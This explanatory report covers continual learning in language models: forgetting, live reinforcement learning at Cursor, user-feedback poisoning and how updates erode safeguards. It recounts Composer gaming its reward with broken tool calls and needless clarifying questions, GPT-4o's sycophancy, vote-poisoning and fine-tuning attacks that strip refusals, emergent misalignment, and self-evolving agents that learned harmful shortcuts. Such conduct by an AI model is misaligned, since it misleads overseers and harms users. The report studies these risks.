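Continual backpropagation periodically picks the least useful unit, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the change doesn't disturb the rest of the network. It then protects the unit from replacement for a fixed number of updates, because the zero outgoing weights would otherwise make it the first candidate for another reset. In the 100-class experiment, this replaced one unit in a 512-unit layer about every 200 updates, and the network showed no loss of plasticity.

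The method adds little computation, but it doesn't prevent forgetting, so the 100-class experiment continued to train on old classes. A simpler option is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It kept the ImageNet networks improving for at least 5,000 tasks, but in the robot experiment it made the weights so small that the robot couldn't settle on a good way of walking. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained all their language models with weight decay, and those models still lost plasticity.

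### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The choice of training data may matter as much as any of these additions. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They taught Qwen2.5-3B to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions and use software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. They measured forgetting with six unrelated benchmarks for the language model, including general knowledge and programming, and with drawer-opening tasks for the robot.

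They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal success on the new task. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with little change to the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar success only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp loss of old skills.

The researchers attribute the difference to how far each method moves the policy from the original. Suppose a model must indicate whether a pictured digit is even or odd by naming any digit of the same kind. For a picture of an even digit, it initially gives "2" a probability of 40%, "4" 10%, and the odd digits 50% together. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and reinforces the correct ones, which ideally leads to 80% for "2" and 20% for "4". Supervised fine-tuning on pictures of even digits that are all labeled "4" leads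 to 100% for "4". Both resulting policies are always right, but the KL divergence from the original is 0.69 for reinforcement learning and 2.30 for supervised fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on this digit task and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. They then checked which measure of change best predicted this forgetting.

| Measure of change | Share of the variation in forgetting it explains |
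|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to new policy | 96% |
| KL divergence, new to original policy | 93% |
| Weight changes, weighted by Fisher information | 58% |
| Changes in internal activations | 52–55% |
| Total weight change | 34% |

All the measures of policy change use only inputs from the new task, so developers can monitor the KL divergence without any old data. In the language models, it explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The Fisher-weighted sum in the third row predicts forgetting less well, which counts against EWC because its penalty has the same form. This may be because the sum approximates KL divergence only for small changes.

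In a further test, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the digit labels to keep the KL divergence as low as possible. This suggests that reinforcement learning is not inherently better at protecting old skills. On chemistry questions, a method that reinforced only correct answers did about as well as GRPO, provided the model had generated the answers itself. That result ruled out a rival study's explanation that learning from wrong answers protects the model. The protection came from on-policy data, which is generated by the same version of the model that is about to be updated.

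On-policy training does not always prevent forgetting. Hübotter and colleagues trained models on test-time curricula with GRPO, an on-policy method, and the models became very bad at unrelated benchmarks. *Learning without Overwriting* cites evidence that reinforcement learning can suppress rare but useful ways of solving a problem, a loss that might not show up in average scores. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a large KL divergence on one task harms performance on others, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

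### Learning from demonstrations on-policy

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but developers often have only examples of good answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use a form of context distillation to turn such examples into on-policy data. The teacher has an expert's answer in its context. The student writes its own answer without it, and training moves the student's probabilities for what it wrote towards the teacher's.

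In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model given a demonstration. The method depends on this teacher being both correct and close to the original model. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right tool call 42% of the time on its own and 100% of the time with a demonstration. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations. When one model learned three tasks in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, but with supervised fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training on the next began.

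This requires the model to generate text during training, which takes more computation than imitating stored answers. It also can't teach a skill that the model fails to pick up from an example in its context. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that SDPO, the related method described in the previous section, balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO when trained on a programming benchmark. But SDPO had poor results with agents, so a method that protects old skills well may still be poor at teaching new ones.

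### A test in a factory

Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks that researchers arranged in sequence. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) instead uses maintenance data collected at Bosch over five years, during which 25 product configurations entered production. A model that predicts when machines need maintenance had to learn each new configuration while still working for the older ones. The machines produce so much sensor data that keeping all of it and retraining repeatedly is often infeasible.

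Feuerriegel combined continual-learning methods with robust optimization, which looks for decisions that still work well when predictions are somewhat wrong. The baselines included ordinary fine-tuning, online learning, methods for adapting models to new conditions, and a separate model for each configuration. Continual learning predicted better than the baselines and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40%.

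The study shows that forgetting costs a real business money and that known remedies can reduce the cost. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the factory's model had one job throughout and engineers could check it against a list of 25 configurations. A chatbot has far more skills, many of which nobody has listed, so its developer can't test them all after every update. The study also doesn't establish that continual updates would be better than full retraining for a business that could afford to store all its data.

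### When to retrain instead

The main alternative is to discard the old network periodically and train a new one on old and new data together. Dohare and colleagues describe this as the most common way to take in a substantial amount of new data. Retraining from scratch avoids both failures because the new network doesn't learn one task after another and has no inactive units left over from earlier training.

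Cost is the main obstacle to fully retraining large language models. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of tens of millions of dollars to train a model on the scale of GPT-4.5. At $30 million a run, monthly retraining would cost $360 million a year. A cheaper method keeps the original pre-trained checkpoint and repeats only the later training, each time on all the data collected since. A round can still damage skills from pre-training, but the damage can't build up over successive updates because each round starts from the same checkpoint.

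Retraining is the better choice when the developer has kept the data, is allowed to use it, and can wait for the result. A tax assistant whose rules change every January can wait for a retrained model. If a coding agent's team renamed half its files this morning, the agent needs the new names now, and they could go into its notes until the next retraining. Retraining also becomes more attractive as updates accumulate. In the 100-class experiment, continued training did better than retraining until the network had learned 40 classes and worse after that, which suggests updating for a while and then retraining from scratch.

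## Products that retrain on their users' behaviour

A developer can update a large model a little at a time using its customers' reactions, even if it can't afford to retrain the model from scratch every week. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has done this several times a day. It has described how it did so for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks.

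### Learning when to make a suggestion

Whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Cursor Tab predicts the next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it handles over 400 million requests a day.

Wrong suggestions are distracting, and often nobody could guess what the programmer will do next, so Tab also has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a separate filter for this in 2022. The filter scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language, and blocked the suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself by reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns +0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with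 probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is positive only if p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. The policy with the highest reward therefore shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. For a threshold of 40%, the rewards would be +0.6 for an accepted suggestion and −0.4 for a rejected one. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

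### Why the data has to be fresh

Tab learns by a policy gradient, which estimates how the average reward would respond to a small change in each weight:

slope of the average reward = average of (reward × slope of the log-probability of the action taken)

The average has to weight actions by how often the current model takes them. Suppose one version of Tab proposes deleting a line in 1 request out of 1,000, and an update raises this to 1 in 10. A log of 10,000 requests from the old version contains about 10 reactions to such deletions, while the same number of requests to the new version would produce about 1,000. The developers could count each old reaction 100 times, but ten reactions are too few to give a reliable estimate of how users respond to deletions.

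Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their reactions before the next training step. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This on-policy data may also help the model keep old skills, as it did in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. But the data contains nothing about suggestions that Tab never shows, so the method depends on some randomness in what the model suggests.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. Cursor doesn't give the underlying rates, but if programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and accept about 30 of them. The number of accepted suggestions would barely change (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), while the number of rejected ones would fall from 70 to 49, so programmers would get about as much help with fewer interruptions. Jackson and colleagues don't separate the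 effect of live training from any other differences between the two models.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce the method with open-source tools. RLinf didn't have enough users, so another language model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10 in their place. A model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.5 to 6.9, overtaking a 32-billion-weight model from the same series, which scored 6.5. But the same scoring model provided both the rewards and the final scores, so the result doesn't show that programmers would prefer the new suggestions.

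### Composer's five-hour loop

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a much larger model. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is fairly easy to simulate but the person directing the agent isn't. Live training avoids this problem by using real people and projects. Each round has four steps.

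1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and Cursor's software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. A training program works out an update and applies it to all the model's weights.
3. Cursor tests the new version for significant regressions. The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and its users' reactions become the data for the next round.

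The whole process takes about five hours. Cursor ran an A/B test, giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5 at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

These are the company's own figures, reported without sample sizes or margins of error. An A/B test is good evidence that a difference comes from the model rather than from a change in users or their tasks, but it is weaker evidence that the code got better. Users may keep an edit because it is right or because they haven't noticed a fault, and the share of edits they keep can also rise if the model stops attempting difficult ones. The gains are small, but Composer 1.5 was already heavily trained, as Cursor had scaled up its reinforcement learning 20-fold from the previous version.

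Most of the training still happens in simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion weights, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, its infrastructure supplier, say live training can't replace this stage because a simulator can run 16 attempts at the same task and compare them, as GRPO requires, but a live request yields only one. Bad attempts also do more harm in live training, where they spoil somebody's work instead of just wasting computer time. Users would also abandon a poor model and stop providing feedback, so live training can only improve a model that is already good.

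Cursor is better placed than most developers to retrain on its users' behaviour because it controls the editor where they work. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the more common situation, in which the provider can't see the user's environment and gets comments or error messages instead of numerical rewards.

### What Cursor and others have done since

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) and *Introducing Grok 4.5* (July) don't mention the live loop. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 together on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor's product, recording how people and agents work on code. That model also learned from users, but from stored records before its release. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. The companies have since trained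 a larger model together, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* doesn't mention live training either. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product became Grok Build at the end of November. It is unclear whether the five-hour loop is still running.

Other companies update less often. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a Meta model for social chat, eight of which the company released on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found users' behaviour too noisy to serve as the main reward, so they relied mainly on paid annotators' rankings. To help select training examples, they used thumbs-ups and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight releases increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch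 a Startup* describes a smaller business, Trajectory, which retrains a customer-support model for the company Decagon on cases where the model fell short.

| Product | What users provide | How training uses it | New versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | As the reward | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Composer | Responses to the agent's work | As the reward | Up to every five hours |
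| Decagon's support agent | Failures, such as passing a customer to a human | As material for retraining | Up to weekly |
| Meta's chat characters | Continued conversations, thumbs-up | To select examples | Eight in about nine months |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | As one of several rewards | Five major updates in about a year |

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

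Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a hard task. A real attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns nothing. Training therefore makes real attempts at hard tasks less likely. Since the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, the alternatives, including broken calls, become more likely even if they are never rewarded directly. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the average of −0.6 for a real attempt.

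The second trick was harder to recognise, because asking a question is often the right response to an unclear request. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but Tab's users haven't asked it for anything. Composer's users have asked for a change, and the reward didn't account for needless questions holding them up.

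As edits became rarer, nothing in the reward pushed the edit rate back up. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

### Do real users expose bad behaviour?

Cursor's engineers accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since it can exploit any flaw in how the company collects users' reactions and converts them into rewards. But they argue that the hacking is also more likely to be caught, because real users notice when their work isn't done, while a simulation just gives the model a higher score. In their view, each attempted hack then reveals a flaw that they can fix.

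Their own cases only partly support this. Monitoring revealed the needless questions, and it works in simulations too. While training Composer 2.5 on simulated tasks, Cursor used automated tools to catch the model reconstructing deleted code from a leftover cache file. Users also can't see how the company scores their reactions, so someone who gets a needless question may just answer it.

The argument also assumes, as the engineers say, that the reward captures what users want. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how this assumption can fail even when the company measures users' reactions correctly. An update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

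The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering one does, at 0.72 to 0.68.

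OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in its A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This wasn't a live loop like Cursor's. Wide use helped expose the fault within days, but the people who exposed it were reacting to the model's character as a whole, while the A/B test had measured ratings, preferences and usage. More A/B test data would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

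Cursor's argument is strongest where a bad result soon becomes obvious to the user. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and users are unlikely to approve of a program that crashes. The argument is weaker for a security flaw that nobody finds for a year, or for personal advice whose consequences nobody traces back to the chatbot. It is weakest for a product built around engagement, because a longer conversation counts as success whether or not it helps the user.

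### Hostile and careless users

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of these came from a feature that repeated whatever a user asked it to, so they aren't evidence that the model had learned anything. Tay still shows the risk of letting strangers shape a public system without adequate filters.

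*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) suggests that one hostile user can do harm even in modern products that collect votes from a great many people. In the attack it describes, a user with no special access gets the model to produce a false statement some of the time and votes for it whenever it appears. Training on those votes can make the model repeat the falsehood in quite different conversations. The attack worked for invented facts, fake financial news and insecure code, and it had little effect on the model's score on a general knowledge test that might have revealed the damage.

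The experiments used models with 7 billion weights, and in the main setup one training example in ten was poisoned. A single person would struggle to reach that share in a product with millions of users. But Hillel and colleagues cite research in which the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, so a larger service might dilute the attack less than expected.

The effect also varies with the model and the training method. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the preference pairs, each of which marks one answer as better than another. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on one model and 7% on another. The models had learned to rank the planted answers higher, but this only partly carried over to the text they generated.

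Careless users are a smaller danger than hostile ones if their mistakes are random. *SAFER* (2025) reports that reversing up to 5% of preference labels at random hardly changed a reward model, which scores answers during training. Reversing carefully chosen labels damaged its safety judgements while leaving its general judgements mostly intact. But the researchers chose those labels using the reward model's internal features, which an ordinary user can't inspect.

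Mistakes that many users share don't cancel out this way, as the preference for flattery shows. Even honest feedback can mislead if a system applies it too broadly. Someone who replies "the total is wrong, and make it a table" has corrected an error and expressed a preference about one document. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes splitting such replies into parts, so that some become default behaviour, some apply only under certain conditions, and the rest reinforce nothing.

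A provider can also limit how much any one account contributes. Meta caps each chat character at 3% of the selected conversations to keep the training data varied. A similar cap per user would make poisoning harder, but it wouldn't stop an attacker with thousands of accounts.

### Private data in shared weights

Training on user sessions can put one customer's information into a model that serves everyone. Suppose a programmer's files contain a password, and the agent copies it into an edit that the programmer keeps. The update then makes every token of the edit slightly more likely, including the password. One such update changes little, but the same password may recur in hundreds of sessions on one project. Training a model to predict the text of stored sessions carries a more direct risk, because the model is trained to reproduce the text itself.

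Meta filters its chat data for privacy before selecting any for training. A filter can detect a phone number by its format, but an unannounced product name that looks like an ordinary word is much harder to detect.

Removing information from a trained model is difficult because no single weight contains it. The surest method is to return to a checkpoint from before the data arrived and repeat the later training without it. If the model is updated every five hours, a deletion request made after 30 days would require redoing 144 updates. The deleted data would still have some influence, because users' later behaviour was partly a reaction to models that had learned from it.

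### Separate weights for each user

Giving each customer separate weights would keep their data apart, and Cursor has said it is exploring versions of Composer for specific organisations. Full copies would be expensive. One copy of the model behind Composer 2 takes up about a terabyte, so 1,000 customers would need about a petabyte of storage. Memory on the serving machines would be a bigger problem, because customers could no longer share one loaded copy.

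Adapters take up much less storage than a full copy of the model for each user. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a million copies would need 14,000 terabytes. If an adapter is one sixty-fourth the size of the model, as in the LoRA example at the start, a million adapters need about 220 terabytes. All users can share the base model in memory, although applying each user's adapter takes some extra computation.

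A single user may also provide too little data. Distinguishing a 30% accept rate from a 31% one with reasonable confidence takes about 17,000 suggestions from each of two versions. Tab's users provide that many almost at once, but one programmer who sees 200 suggestions a day would need almost six months. Saved notes are usually a cheaper way to handle individual preferences, while a large organisation might produce enough data to train its own adapter.

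### Undoing a bad update

OpenAI began to roll out the sycophantic GPT-4o update on Thursday, 24 April 2025. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

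Swapping the weights can itself be much faster. When training Composer 2, Cursor and Fireworks sent only the differences between successive versions, which could be 20 times smaller than the full model. The receiving machines reconstructed the new weights exactly and paused for about 30 seconds to load them. Cursor uses the same technology for live updates, so it should be able to restore an old checkpoint quickly if it has kept one.

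Deciding which checkpoint to restore is harder. If a fault appeared three days ago, a model retrained every five hours may have gone through 14 further versions, each trained on reactions to the one before. Going back discards every useful improvement since then, and the developer needs to check whether the fault affected the reactions collected over those three days before it can safely reuse them. Restoring the old weights also doesn't repair code that the faulty version wrote or correct advice that people have already followed. And if each of several hundred updates makes a model slightly more agreeable or slightly less willing to refuse, every version may pass a comparison with the one before, leaving no obvious checkpoint to restore.

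## How repeated updates can change a model's values and safeguards

During training, a chatbot learns to refuse dangerous requests. This behaviour is stored in the same weights as everything else it knows, so later training can weaken it. Later training can also weaken the rest of the chatbot's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour and apparent aims match what its developers intended. Researchers have measured this kind of damage after short periods of training or note-taking, but they can still only predict whether an agent that learns for months would come to pursue different goals.

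### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on several kinds of data. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most harmful, and the table shows the share that scored 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama-2, before | After |
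|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (another ordinary set) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 10 examples of a very obedient assistant | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The last two rows are attacks. Training on the harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and the obedience examples contained nothing toxic, so OpenAI's moderation tool didn't flag them. The first two rows are more relevant to a product that learns from its users, because nobody meant any harm. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may conflict with learning to refuse.

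Mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 examples, and was 22.1% with 1,000. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the loss of alignment as a structural property of fine-tuning and proposes choosing training examples by their gradients.

### Refusing as a skill that a model can forget

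If refusing is a skill like any other, methods for reducing catastrophic forgetting might also protect it. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-2-7B in *Unforgotten Safety*. They first trained the model on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals and half requests that only sounded harmful, paired with normal answers. Then they fine-tuned it on 5,000 school mathematics problems and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. In some runs, they replaced a share of the mathematics problems with harmful examples, as a malicious customer might.

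The most reliable method, dark experience replay (DER), keeps 250 harmful requests from the safety training, along with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During the mathematics training, it adds a penalty for drifting from those scores:

λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

Suppose the safe model scored "Sorry" at 5 and "Sure" at 1 as the first word of its answer, which makes "Sorry" about 55 times as likely. If training moves both scores to 3, the two words become equally likely, and the penalty is λ × (4 + 4). Ordinary replay uses only the text of the refusal, while the stored scores also record how much more likely the safe model was to refuse than to comply.

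A-GEM removes from each update any part that would increase the loss on the stored safety examples. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal response to the new data close to the safe model's, without storing any examples.

| Method | Complies after clean training | With 10% harmful data | With 20% harmful data | Refuses harmless requests (10% harmful data) | Mathematics solved (clean training) |
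|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 1.3% | 24.8% |
| EWC | 44.8% | – | – | – | 23.8% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | – | – | 22.6% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 3.0% | 20.4% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 22.0% |

DER kept compliance with harmful requests very low and reduced mathematics performance only modestly, but the model also refused about one in seven harmless requests that looked suspicious. EWC did poorly, which fits the earlier finding that importance-weighted changes in the weights predict forgetting only weakly. The damage also depends on the fine-tuning task. After plain fine-tuning to classify film reviews, the model complied with only 6.2% of harmful requests, so the structural description may overstate how uniform the problem is.

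Replay worked much better for Alssum and colleagues than for Qi and colleagues, perhaps because Alssum's team could replay the same examples that had taught the model to refuse.

The study also covers a single round of fine-tuning. If each update cut the refusal rate by a thousandth of its current value, 500 updates would lower it from 99% to 60%. A developer would therefore need to compare each version with the original release as well as with the previous one.

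### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Training can also make a model behave badly in areas the training data didn't cover. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which each answer contained a security flaw and didn't warn about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of questions that had nothing to do with code, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. With GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

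They call this emergent misalignment, and their control experiments suggest that the important factor is the intention the training examples imply. Models trained on secure code didn't show it, nor did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. Models trained to stop refusing complied with openly harmful requests but didn't become broadly malicious. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so a test of refusals alone could miss their misalignment.

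One explanation is that "behave maliciously" is an easier rule to learn than "put flaws in code but otherwise behave well". *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow rule, but that the broad one is more stable and efficient. It also reports that surveyed experts had failed to predict the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) identifies patterns of internal activity that correspond to misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" pattern controlled the effect most strongly.

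Researchers disagree about how often training on insecure code makes a model misaligned more broadly. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models twice each on secure code and twice each on insecure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect both times. Three others showed it once. Schreiber and Goldstein also note that the original 20% rate came from eight questions the original researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

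They found that the misbehaviour usually came late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, when it was still no more misaligned than the version trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a 32-billion-weight model, whose coding skill kept improving after the misalignment appeared. The two results come from different models and tests, and a slight increase in misalignment may not be statistically significant. Early stopping is also harder to apply to a product that keeps training, because its developer would have to check for misalignment after every update.

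The kind of data also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the harmful characters back to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic pairs of instructions and responses with the same content did. This suggests that a model that trains on its own conversations, which already consist of instructions and responses, may be at greater risk than one that learns by reading the news. Betley and colleagues also cite research in which training on reward hacking caused emergent misalignment, so tricks like Composer's broken tool calls could in principle cause it too, in addition to wasting work.

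Repairing a misaligned model may take little data. Wang and colleagues restored one model's alignment with a few hundred harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how reliable such repairs are by training a 14-billion-weight model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to repair it, and a second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. Developers of a product that keeps learning would therefore need to check that a repair lasts.

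### Agents that get worse through their own experience

In all these experiments, people chose the training data. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead studies agents that produce their own training material, notes, tools or procedures, and calls the resulting harm misevolution.

Updating a model's weights can weaken its safeguards even when the training data contains nothing openly harmful. One study tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents programming problems and trains on solving them. Safety scores fell in every model tested. In two models with 7 billion weights, tested every 10 steps for 200 steps, the scores trended gradually downward. Safety training afterwards raised one model's safe rate only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the Absolute-Zero training.

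A coding agent's notes weakened its safeguards even though its weights stayed fixed. The agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds fixing software bugs and summarising the strategies that worked. With those notes in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling it to treat the notes as references and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9%. The experiment didn't test notes of similar length on an unrelated subject, so part of the effect may come from filling the context with programming advice.

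Notes can also mislead an agent about what people want. The researchers wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each linking a shortcut to good ratings. Leading models often took the shortcut at the expense of the customer or the business when given these histories, but never without them. In a separate simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent behaved steadily until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This decline came from a single experience, unlike the gradual loss of safety during self-training.

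Procedures can cause harm without looking harmful. In one experiment, a program that optimised how an agent wrote code produced a procedure in which the agent made three attempts and combined the results. The share of harmful requests the agent carried out rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, because the combining step favoured the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous one. The experiments on tools are weaker evidence of change over time. Agents created or used tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but a model that writes insecure code will do so whether or not it saves the code for later.

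*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of self-modification by pairing each agent that could change itself with an otherwise identical one that couldn't. Both worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The first tasks were ordinary, but feedback encouraged the agents to do complete, efficient work. The researchers then turned off self-modification and gave both agents new tasks, all of which they could complete safely.

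The self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and their partners failed none. These figures exaggerate the difference, because a search program had rewritten the tasks to find cases where only the self-modifying agent failed. Across every version of the tasks that the program tried, the self-modifying agents failed 32% and their partners failed 24%. This comparison is more informative, although the search still favoured tasks that exposed failures in the self-modifying agents. The changes also helped the agents complete more tasks in the final tests, 47.2% compared with 35.7% for their partners.

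Failures typically began when an agent applied a sensible lesson too widely. One agent built a tool that hid private details only on request, though it should have hidden them by default. Agents that changed their tools failed more often (55.8%) than those that changed their instructions (38.8%) or memory (37.1%). *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also reports that agents whose models stayed fixed became less safe after storing experience only from harmless tasks.

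### Three ways an agent's goals might change

These experiments measure systems after at most a few hundred rounds or training steps. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a series of posts on language-model agents, looks further ahead and predicts three ways an agent's goals and values might change during use.

Developers lose control over what the model learns after release. Before release, a company can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add ones that reinforce good character. After release, what gets rewarded depends on the job. The post compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative after years in sales. Safety training also loses the advantage of being the last stage of training. For example, an agent might later learn dangerous chemistry that the company left out of the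 pre-training data, and a malicious user could supply the material one harmless-looking piece at a time.

One response is to limit how far updates can move the agent from the version its developer tested. The limit has to apply to the total change since release. It also restricts how much the agent can learn, and a developer whose competitors accept no such limit may be tempted to relax it.

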